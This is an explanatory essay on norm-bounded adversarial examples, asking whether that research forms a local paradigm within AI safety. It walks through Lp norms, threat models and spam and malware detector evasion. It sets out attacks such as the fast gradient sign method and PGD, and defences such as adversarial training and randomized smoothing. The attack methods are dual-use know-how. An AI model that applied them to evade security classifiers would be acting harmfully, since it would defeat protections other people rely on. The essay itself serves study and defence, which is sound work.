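# Norm-bounded adversarial examples as a local paradigm in AI safety research

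## What do "norm-bounded adversarial example" and "local paradigm" mean?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In the best-known cases, the attacker alters the pixels of a photograph so slightly that a person would hardly notice, and a program that labeled the original correctly mislabels the altered version. From about 2014, a large literature grew around one version of this problem, in which the alteration must stay within a limit set by a norm, a mathematical measure of size. Machine-learning researchers posed the problem in language borrowed from computer security. Some researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, then took it up as a tractable part of their own subject.

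NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports more than 11,000 papers in the wider field of adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024, though that count also includes work on tampering with training data and extracting private information from models. AI safety as a whole has never had a single, exactly stated problem like that of norm-bounded adversarial examples. People usually discuss this lack in the vocabulary of Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science, and "local paradigm" builds on his terms.

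### Pictures as numbers

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and ships. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns a score for each class. The class with the highest score is the classifier's label for the picture. The scores depend on the function's weights, which are adjustable numbers, and a modern model has millions of them or more.

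Training adjusts the classifier's weights to lower a loss, a number that is low when the classifier gives the right class a high score and high when it does not. The gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. A training program computes the gradient, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the pixel values, and shift the pixels in the direction that raises the loss.

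### A broad sense and a narrow one

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of an adversarial example. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, adopted a broad definition that includes any input an attacker made to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles another input. For instance, spammers put their advertisements into images that they draw from scratch to get past a filter. Such an image is an adversarial example under this definition, even though it is not an altered copy of a harmless original.

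Much of the literature uses "adversarial example" in a narrower sense, for a slightly changed copy of an input that the model handled correctly. NIST's terminology also includes similarity to an original. The narrow sense goes back to an early and surprising finding about image classifiers by Christian Szegedy and colleagues. Researchers need an exact definition of "slightly" before they can work with it.

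### Measuring a small change

Write the original picture as x and the change as δ, a list with one entry for each pixel value. The altered picture is x + δ. For any p from 1 upwards, the Lp norm of the change is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, and with p = 2 it is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change comes to dominate the sum, and the limit, L-infinity, is simply the size of that largest change. L0 counts how many entries changed at all. (Strictly speaking L0 is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count where it was, but the literature calls it one.)

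Suppose an attacker changes four pixel values by 8/255 each, or eight of the 255 steps between black and full brightness. L0 is the number of values changed, which is 4. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes, which is 32/255. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, √(4 × (8/255)²) = 16/255. L-infinity is the size of the largest change, which is 8/255. The table compares this case with two others.

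| Measure | Four values changed by 8/255 | All 3,072 values changed by 8/255 | One value changed from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 3,072 | 1 |
| L1 | 32/255 (about 0.13) | about 96.4 | 1 |
| L2 | 16/255 (about 0.06) | about 1.74 | 1 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 8/255 (about 0.03) | 1 |

The choice of norm therefore determines which changes an attacker can make. Under an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the attacker can change every pixel, but can't move any value by more than 8 steps on the 0–255 scale, so adding a single bright dot is not allowed. Under an L0 limit of 1, the attacker can add the dot because one pixel can change by any amount, but every other pixel must stay the same.

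Researchers call the limit epsilon, written ε, and a common value for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in L-infinity. A norm-bounded perturbation is a change δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, and all the pictures that such changes can produce make up the Lp ball around x. The definition relies on an assumption that Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) spell out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which is that a change that is small by the chosen measure doesn't alter the picture's true class. If x shows a frog, so does every picture in the ball. This assumption is very useful in practice because researchers can generate thousands of attacked pictures and check the classifier's answers against the original labels without anyone having to relabel the pictures.

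### Threat models

A norm and a budget limit how much the attacker may change an input, but they don't specify the attacker's goal or knowledge. In computer security, a threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence needs a threat model even when its inventors have no interest in security, because nobody can test or refute the claim that a classifier is robust without knowing what it is supposed to be robust to.

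An attack is untargeted if the attacker will accept any wrong label, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. The goal can be narrower still in some applications. For example, a company that screens software for malicious code worries about malicious programs being classified as harmless, and may care little about the opposite mistake.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. NIST adds a grey-box category for attackers with partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues defend assuming white-box access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even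 if the enemy knows how it works. The defender may still keep a small secret, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input, much as a cryptographer publishes the algorithm but hides the key. A model that withstands a white-box attacker will also withstand a black-box attacker with the same goals and powers, but the converse does not hold.

Attackers differ most in their capabilities. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range from attackers who must make undetectable changes to a given input to attackers who may submit any input. They also consider who moves first. If the attacker has to commit to a method before the defender builds the model, the defender can train on examples of the attack, which makes defense much easier.

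### The standard rules

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences and found well over fifty that studied nearly the same game between an attacker and a defender. Many of the papers never stated the rules, so Gilmer and colleagues had to infer them from each paper's testing procedure. Under the standard rules, the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the same distribution as the test data and may add any perturbation whose Lp norm is at most ε. The attacker wins if the classifier's label is then wrong or, in the targeted version, if it is the particular wrong label the attacker wanted. Gilmer and colleagues also assume that the defender moves first and must be ready for whatever the attacker does next.

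As a formula, let y be the true label of x, let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives, and let L(x, y) be its loss. The attacker looks for

δₘₐₓ = the δ that makes L(x + δ, y) largest, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

and wins if f(x + δₘₐₓ) ≠ y. The loss stands in for the thing the attacker really wants, a changed label, because a label either flips or stays put and so offers no slope to climb.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a specified attack within the budget. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 test pictures correctly and an attack causes it to mislabel 40 of those 90, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. The ten pictures it originally mislabeled count as errors in both scores, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged.

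Researchers usually cannot find the true δₘₐₓ, so they approximate it with a search. A stronger search may find a perturbation that causes a misclassification where a weaker one found none, so robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on the true value.

### Kuhn's vocabulary

While spending the academic year 1958–59 among social scientists, Kuhn noticed how openly they disagreed about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists seldom disagreed in this way, although he doubted that they had firmer answers. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) attributed the difference to paradigms, which he described as past research that everyone in a field accepts and that, for some period, shows them what good problems and solutions look like. Newton's *Opticks* did this for the study of light in the eighteenth century. Normal science extends such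 an achievement without disputing its foundations. Most of it consists of solving puzzles, which are problems defined by shared rules and expected to have a solution, so when an attempt fails, people blame the scientist rather than the theory.

A field whose researchers share no accepted achievement, problems or standards is usually called "preparadigmatic". Before Newton, several schools of optics held rival views of what light was. Each author had to rebuild the subject from the beginning, and wrote as much in response to the other schools as about nature. Kuhn granted that they were scientists who made real discoveries, but he thought their work added up to "something less than science".

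One sympathetic reader counted at least twenty-two senses of "paradigm" in Kuhn's book. In a 1969 postscript, Kuhn reduced them to two. The first is everything that the members of a scientific community share, from laws to values, which he renamed the "disciplinary matrix". The second, which he thought was deeper, is the exemplar, a concrete solved problem that shows a community how to pose and solve others. The inclined plane and the conical pendulum are exemplars for physics students. Students may know the formula for force by heart and still fail the exercises at the end of the chapter, until they learn to see a new problem as like one they have already solved.

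The postscript also changed what "preparadigmatic" can mean. Kuhn now held that the competing schools of an immature field have their own paradigms, and that maturity brings the kind of paradigm that supplies puzzles and clues to their solution.

A paradigm does not have to govern a whole science. Kuhn wrote that it governs a group of practitioners in the first instance, and he estimated that a typical specialist community has perhaps a hundred members, sometimes far fewer. He thought even a revolution, in his sense of the word, could take place in a community of fewer than twenty-five people. Specialists who share a general theory can learn it through such different applications that they disagree about elementary matters. Kuhn tells of an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes and the physicist said no, both without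 hesitation.

### Alignment and the local paradigm

AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems do what people want of them, though some would dispute even this loose description. Alignment researchers often call their field preparadigmatic. *Pre-paradigmatic*, a short note from Dovetail, a research group that works on the theory of agents, attributes this to the lack of a generally accepted set of concepts, theories and methods. The note adds that people broadly agree on a cluster of phenomena and problems that a paradigm should cover.

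Researchers may not agree even that much. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, distinguish three meanings of "alignment" among researchers. An aligned system may be one that reliably does the tasks its developers intend, one that does not create or worsen harmful trends in the society that uses it, or a very capable future system that does not pursue its own aims against human interests. These goals can conflict. Someone who worries about misinformation will welcome a method that stops language models from inventing facts, while someone who worries about a takeover may object to it because it makes the models more competent without adding a safeguard. Jha and colleagues trace such conflicts partly to different ideas of where the harm will come from. (They also call these ideas "threat models", in a looser sense than security researchers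 do.) Their analysis shows that one name covers rival problems, much as "optics" did before Newton, but it is conceptual and does not count how many researchers hold each view.

A field in that state may still contain better-organised specialties. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* argues that one of them is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. It identifies a paradigm there and, within it, two successive "waves (mini paradigms)", the second of which has run into a crisis. The essay, which began as a talk, describes its own argument as "vague and handwavy", and others could draw the boundaries elsewhere. Still, it looks for a paradigm in a specialty rather than in alignment as a whole, as Kuhn's postscript recommends.

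Here, a local paradigm means a shared problem, with shared methods and standards, that organises one specialty within a field that has none of these as a whole. The term isn't praise, since a specialty could have a local paradigm and still spend years on a badly chosen problem. A specialty could also have the outward signs of one, such as common tests and vocabulary, without any achievement that Kuhn would have accepted as an exemplar.

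Research on norm-bounded adversarial examples centered on a problem that can be stated in one line of mathematics, and it attracted people who otherwise disagreed about what AI safety was for. Critics objected that its rules didn't describe any attacker that anyone could name. Was this research normal science in Kuhn's sense? And what did AI safety, which has no general paradigm, gain or lose when some of its researchers adopted such a precisely defined problem?

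## Where did the standard problem come from, and how do its attacks and defences work?

Spammers were fooling classifiers a decade before researchers began putting norm bounds on changes to photographs. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the first paper on adversarial machine learning to 2004 and call it a misconception that the field began in 2014. The early researchers studied people who were already attacking spam filters and malware detectors. Gilmer and colleagues note that those who later studied images worked largely apart from this earlier group. The image researchers arrived at some of the same mathematics, but they had no comparable attacker to study.

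### Spam and malware

Around 2000, a simple statistical method called naive Bayes was good at catching spam. Spammers soon learned to add innocent words to their emails and to break up suspicious words with punctuation. When engineers adjusted the filters, the spammers found new tricks. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each feature of the message that the adversary changes reduces its payoff, and getting the message through increases its payoff by a set amount.

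A naive Bayes filter scores each word by how much more common it is in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores, and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Suppose a message is 4 points over the threshold. The spammer could make one change that lowers the total by 4 and costs 5, or two changes that each lower it by 2 and cost 1 and 2. The spammer prefers the second plan because it costs only 3 in total, provided that getting the message through is worth more than that. Dalvi and colleagues called the cheapest successful disguise the "minimum cost camouflage". Finding it exactly is computationally hard, but they gave an algorithm that approximates it as closely as desired. They then worked out how a filter should classify messages if spammers behave this way, and in their spam experiments this filter could greatly outperform the ordinary one. The analysis assumed that each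 side knows the other's costs, which they admitted was unlikely in practice.

The price of a change kept the model tied to real spammers, who won't rewrite an advertisement so thoroughly that it stops selling anything. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly, and wrote the attacker's cost as

a(x) = a₁|x₁ − x₁ᵃ| + … + aₙ|xₙ − xₙᵃ|,

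where xᵃ is the message the attacker would ideally send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. If every aᵢ is 1, this is the L1 norm of the change. Here, though, the norm measures the attacker's expense.

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Marco Barreno and colleagues sorted attacks into those that corrupt the training data and those that target the trained system in use. According to Gilmer and colleagues, Barreno's group also distinguished a spammer who wants to get any advertisement past the filter from one who must deliver a particular message. Only the second spammer has a fixed starting point, as the attacker in the standard problem does.

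By 2013 researchers had a gradient attack with an explicit limit on distance. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, considered a detector that computes a number g(x) for each file x and reports malware when g(x) is positive. The attacker starts from a malicious file x⁰ and looks for

the x that makes g(x) smallest, subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ dₘₐₓ,

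where d is a measure of distance and dₘₐₓ is the most the attacker can change. The search computes the gradient of g, takes a small step in the direction that lowers g, and moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region if the step went too far. It repeats this until the improvement becomes negligible. An attacker who can't see inside the detector trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that.

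Biggio and colleagues wanted the distance to reflect the effort an attack takes, so the right measure would depend on the application. In PDF malware, their main test, an attacker can add content to a file but can't feasibly remove it, a constraint that a distance can't express. The attack's search could also reach regions far from any real file, where the detector's output meant little, so they added a term that drew the search towards known harmless files. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a review of PDF attacks, reports that early gradient attacks needed very few added keywords to evade detection, and fewer than ten against a linear detector.

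### The 2013 finding about image networks

Biggio and colleagues published a few months before the paper that made adversarial examples famous, but the two groups worked at about the same time. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a written version of a keynote lecture, Goodfellow (2018) says his first record of the work behind the later paper is an email from 2012. He co-authored that paper and coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write it.

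Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were trying to understand what deep networks learn, and security was not their motive. They asked how far one must move a picture x before a network gives it a chosen wrong label l. In symbols, they looked for the change δ that makes

‖δ‖₂ as small as possible, subject to f(x + δ) = l,

with every pixel value staying between 0 and 1. Since they could not solve this exactly, they minimised c‖δ‖ plus the network's loss for the label l. A large c keeps the change small, while a small c gives priority to the wrong label. They searched over values of c, using a general-purpose optimisation method called L-BFGS for each. This attack has no epsilon, since it looks for the smallest change that works instead of the most damaging change within a budget.

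The search succeeded for every picture they tried, on every network they studied. One network was AlexNet, a leading network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs usually sorted into 1,000 classes. They altered a random selection of photographs so that AlexNet labeled all of them "ostrich", and the changes were hard to see until magnified ten times.

Until about 2013, Goodfellow recalls, image classifiers made so many ordinary mistakes that another way to cause them drew little interest. By then networks were matching people on some benchmarks, and researchers generally assumed that a network that labeled a photograph correctly would also label nearly identical pictures correctly. Tests with random noise seemed to support this. Szegedy and colleagues added enough noise to MNIST's handwritten digits to make them barely readable, and a network still labeled about half of them correctly.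 Adversarial changes about one sixteenth that size reduced its accuracy to zero.

The changes also caused errors in networks they were not designed for. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training set into two halves, and trained two networks of different shapes on the first half and another on the second. They built adversarial examples against one of the first pair and enlarged the changes somewhat. The other network trained on the same half mislabeled 98% of these examples, and the network trained on the second half mislabeled 43%. Random noise of the same size caused under 3% errors. Without the enlargement, the error rates were only 26% and 6%, so the changes did transfer, but how well they did so depended heavily on their size.

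Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might be like the rational numbers, which are vanishingly rare among the real numbers yet lie arbitrarily close to every one of them. Ordinary test sets would then almost never contain an adversarial example, even though every test picture had one nearby. The suggestion did not explain why different networks would fail on the same pictures.

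### The fast gradient sign method

A year later, in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that adversarial examples arose because the networks were too simple, with outputs that changed almost linearly as the input changed. Earlier accounts had blamed the networks' complexity.

Consider a purely linear classifier, whose score is w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Adding a change δ to the picture moves the score by

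w₁δ₁ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under an L-infinity budget, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε. To raise the score as much as possible, the attacker adds ε wherever the weight is positive and subtracts ε wherever it is negative. Each term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, so the score rises by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. Suppose every weight has size 0.01 and the budget is 8/255. Each value contributes only about 0.0003 to the score, but the contributions all point the same way and add up to

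3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96.

If the attacker chose the signs at random, most of the contributions would cancel, typically leaving √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017. The aligned change is therefore about 55 times as effective as the random one, even though both move every value by the same amount and may look like the same faint noise to a person. If the weights stay the same size, the aligned effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random effect grows only in proportion to its square root, so the gap is wider for larger pictures.

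A neural network is not linear, but over a short distance its loss is roughly

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ,

where g₁, …, gₙ are the entries of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values. The gradient now plays the part of the weights, and the same reasoning gives

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

Here ∇ₓL is that gradient, and "sign" replaces each positive entry with +1 and each negative entry with −1, leaving zeros unchanged. This attack, called the fast gradient sign method, needs only one gradient computation, whereas L-BFGS needed a long search.

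On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, the method made a simple linear classifier mislabel 99.9% of test pictures. A maxout network, a type of neural network, mislabeled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s. For a two-class linear model, the sign method finds exactly the most damaging change within the budget, and it raised this model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

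The linear account could also explain why attacks transfer. If networks trained on the same task all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, they have similar gradients and similar weaknesses. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues compared the mistakes of the maxout network with those of a linear classifier. When both mislabeled an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function network, which responds to closeness to a stored pattern and is far from linear, agreed with the maxout network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that linear behaviour was a major cause of transfer but didn't explain all of it.

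*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as generally accepted, but later measurements counted against the strong version of it. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and behave linearly within each. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its adversarial version should usually lie in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they do not, and that the line between them tends to cross more regions than a line in a random direction. This undermines the claim that networks are linear over the distance an attack covers. The sign method still works, because it only needs the gradient to point towards higher loss.

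Because the method took so little computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could also use it during training. They gave equal weight to the loss on each original picture and the loss on its attacked version, and generated new attacks as the network changed. This was an early form of adversarial training. The maxout network's error rate fell from 89.4% to 17.9% on attacked digits, and from 0.94% to 0.84% on unaltered ones. Training with random noise of the same size instead left the error rate under attack between 86% and 91%, as expected given that the contributions of random noise tend to cancel.

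### A toy problem

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did not present the norm ball as a model of a real attacker. Gilmer and colleagues, with Goodfellow among them, write that the three intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would carry over to other problems. (A later section looks at whether it did.)

Evaluation was easy because researchers could reuse the original picture's label for every attacked version. Goodfellow calls the norm-ball game the drosophila of adversarial machine learning, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is convenient. He adds that the game is not a current security problem.

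Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the perturbations have to be invisible. He says that epsilon should be as large as it can be without changing the true class, so that researchers can test as many inputs as possible. He defends the L-infinity norm on the same grounds, using a comparison of MNIST digits. In one picture, he added random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel to a 4, which a person could still read. The noisy 4 was 4.8 away from the original in L2, but the closest 4 and 9 in the comparison were only 2.83 apart, so an L2 ball large enough to include the harmless noise could also include digits of another class. In L-infinity, the noisy 4 was 0.3 away from the original, and the closest digits of different classes were 0.76 apart. An L-infinity ball could therefore include the noisy 4 and exclude those digits, because the norm prevents an attacker from concentrating the whole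 change on the few pixels that turn a 4 into a 9.

These statements come from 2018, four years after the original paper and after many defences had failed, so hindsight may have influenced them. But the 2014 paper does contain the central idea. In it, Goodfellow and colleagues compare adversarial training to asking a person to label new points, except that the labeler copies labels from nearby points. They also present adversarial examples mainly as evidence that networks haven't learned the concepts behind the labels, and hardly at all as a threat from attackers.

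### Projected gradient descent

The fast gradient sign method takes one large step in a direction that it computed at the starting point. If the loss curves along the way, that direction may be a poor guide by the end. An attacker can do better by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. This is projected gradient descent, usually shortened to PGD. (The attacker actually climbs the loss, but the name comes from the general method for minimising a function under a constraint.)

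Under an L-infinity budget, the attack runs as follows:

1. Start at a random point in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Project back into the ball, by resetting any value that has moved more than ε from the original to the nearest allowed value. Also keep every value within the range of a valid picture.
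5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If the label has not changed, start again from another random point.

As a formula, one round is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection in step 4. Take a pixel value of 100 on the 0–255 scale, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2. The value may range from 92 to 108. Suppose the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient is positive in the first two rounds. It moves to 107, then to 109, which is outside the range, and the projection brings it back to 108. If the gradient then turns negative because other pixels have changed in the meantime, the value moves down to 106. The single-step method could never make this correction. For an L2 budget, the projection instead shrinks the whole change until its length is ε.

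Biggio and colleagues had used the same cycle of stepping and projecting against malware detectors. PGD became the standard attack on images after *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) examined how good its solutions were. The loss of a neural network has many separate peaks within the ball, and a search that climbs the nearest one might miss a much higher one elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack from 100,000 random starting points around each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The searches ended at different peaks of very similar height, with no extreme outliers.

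They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, so a network that withstood PGD would withstand all such attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system only needs to be secure against attackers with realistic computing power. They also granted that inputs with much higher loss might exist where gradient methods rarely find them. The conjecture also assumes that gradients are informative, but a defence can make them useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples, and this caused a great deal of trouble in testing.

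Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner published another influential attack in 2016. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change that produces a wrong label. They replaced the ordinary loss with a term based on the gap between the score of the attacker's chosen class and the highest score of any other class. Once the chosen class leads by a margin that the attacker sets, a larger lead no longer improves this term, so the search can focus on shrinking the change. *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* (Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot, 2018) reports that, with new objectives and a better optimiser, the attack found smaller perturbations than L-BFGS had. Researchers also use the Carlini–Wagner objective inside PGD, as Mądry and colleagues did in their tests.

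### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into one formula. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training data small. They looked instead for the weights that give

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner part, the maximum over δ, is the attacker's problem under the standard rules. In the outer part, the defender chooses weights so that even the worst allowed change does little damage. The fast gradient sign method and PGD are two ways of approximating the inner maximum, and adversarial training is a way of solving the outer problem. Minimising a worst case was an old idea in statistics, which Mądry and colleagues trace to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

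The training program takes a batch of pictures, runs PGD on each against the current weights, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked versions only. John Danskin proved that, for sufficiently smooth functions, the gradient at the worst-case input is the right one to follow for the outer problem. Neural networks don't meet his theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate maximum, but the loss under attack still fell steadily. The main drawback is computing time. With seven PGD steps, each update needs about eight gradient computations, compared with one in ordinary training.

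At larger budgets, networks trained against the single-step fast gradient sign method learned to resist only the narrow set of changes it produces and had no resistance to PGD. Networks also had to be large enough for training against PGD to work. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks this way, the networks gave every picture the same label, although networks of that size could learn to classify unaltered pictures well. This is probably because the classifier has to separate whole balls of pictures instead of single points, which takes a more complicated boundary.

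The budget was 0.3 for MNIST, on pixel values from 0 to 1, and 8 for CIFAR-10, on the 0–255 scale. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks under several attacks.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, short run | 93.2% (40 steps) | 50.0% (7 steps) |
| PGD, strongest run | 89.3% (100 steps, 20 restarts) | 45.8% (20 steps) |
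| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner objective | 94.0% (40 steps) | 46.8% (30 steps) |
| PGD on a separately trained copy, strongest run | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The MNIST result was a large improvement, since the accuracy of an undefended network of the same design fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under the fast gradient sign method alone. The CIFAR-10 network mislabeled more than half of the attacked pictures, and its clean accuracy was about eight points below the 95.2% that the same architecture reached with ordinary training. In both columns, measured accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. The CIFAR-10 network would have seemed ten points more robust if Mądry and colleagues had tested it only with the single-step attack.

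They called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory" but thought that larger networks and further work along the same lines would improve it. They released both networks and invited others to attack them. Goodfellow describes the problem as a toy game for basic research, whereas they wrote of a "concrete security guarantee" and concluded that secure neural networks were within reach. The mathematics was the same, so a reader could take a paper on the norm ball as a study of how networks generalise or as a step towards protecting real systems.

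### Randomized smoothing

PGD can show that a network is vulnerable, but its failure to find an adversarial example doesn't prove that none exists. Certified robustness requires such a proof. Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested one approach in 2013. For each layer of AlexNet, they computed a limit on how much the layer could magnify a change in its input. If the product of these limits were small, no small perturbation could have a large effect. But the product for the eight layers is nearly 800,000, a bound so loose that it rules out almost nothing. Later methods were tighter, but by 2019 the exact ones still could not handle networks with more than about 100,000 internal values.

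Randomized smoothing avoids analysing the network. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues first used it to certify robustness, and Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the best possible guarantee for it. The method turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a new classifier g. To classify a picture x, g adds fresh Gaussian noise to each of many copies of x, runs f on all of them, and returns the most common label. Every pixel value in a copy receives an independent random amount of noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.

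A small change to x can't alter the vote very much, because the cloud of noisy copies around x + δ overlaps heavily with the cloud around x. Let p_A be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every picture within an L2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. It gives 0 for a probability of 50% and about 1.28 for 90%. If one knows only p_A, the safe assumption is that all the remaining votes go to a single rival, so p_B = 1 − p_A. The formula then becomes

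R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose σ is 0.5 and the base classifier labels 90% of the noisy copies "frog". The certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. Within that L2 distance, an attacker could change one pixel value by about 163 of the 255 steps, or a hundred values by about 16 steps each, and the smoothed classifier would still label the image "frog". If the base classifier labelled 99% of the copies "frog", the radius would be 1.16, and if it labelled barely half that way, the radius would be close to zero.

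The proof finds the base classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that would give "frog" for 90% of the noisy copies. This classifier divides the space of pictures in two with a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. For this worst case, moving the picture by a distance r lowers the probability of "frog" to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ converts positions on the bell curve back into probabilities. With the numbers above and r = 0.64, this is Φ(1.28 − 1.28) = 50%, the point at which "frog" loses its majority. Because this classifier is consistent with the 90% vote, nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone.

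Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it. They used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and 100,000 more to find a value that p_A almost certainly exceeds. Their certificates therefore have a chance of error, which they capped at 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. The base classifier had to learn to recognise noisy pictures, so they added the same kind of noise during training.

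The ImageNet results were the first reasonably strong certificates at that scale. The clean accuracies in the table are for the smoothed classifiers, and each row uses the noise level that worked best for that radius.

| L2 radius | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy | Noise level σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% | 1.00 |

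More noise allows larger certificates but hides more of the picture, which lowers clean accuracy. The certified radii are also small compared with the changes allowed in the L-infinity problem. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and changing every one of them by 4/255 gives a change with an L2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. An L2 certificate can therefore be sound and still cover only a small part of what an L-infinity attacker may do.

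### How the budgets became fixed

The early papers used whatever budget suited the experiment, which made their results hard to compare. Goodfellow and colleagues used 0.25 for MNIST, 0.1 for rescaled CIFAR-10 images, and 0.007 for an ImageNet demonstration. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another group tested the fast gradient sign method on ImageNet with budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 scale.

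The datasets were already standard in machine learning, and each gradually acquired a standard budget. Other researchers adopted the values in Mądry and colleagues' experiments, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and later work on ImageNet settled on 4/255. Researchers could then compare a new defence with older ones using a single number per dataset.

The reasons for these sizes varied. The 2014 paper first argues from the precision of the data: an 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255, so a classifier should not react to them. But the paper's MNIST budget of 0.25 is about 64 times that, and is justified on the grounds that people can still read the digits. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so the ink remains distinguishable from the background even when each pixel moves by a quarter of the range. Mądry and colleagues describe the ball as a way to capture which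 pictures look alike, and add that better measures of similarity are an important subject for research.

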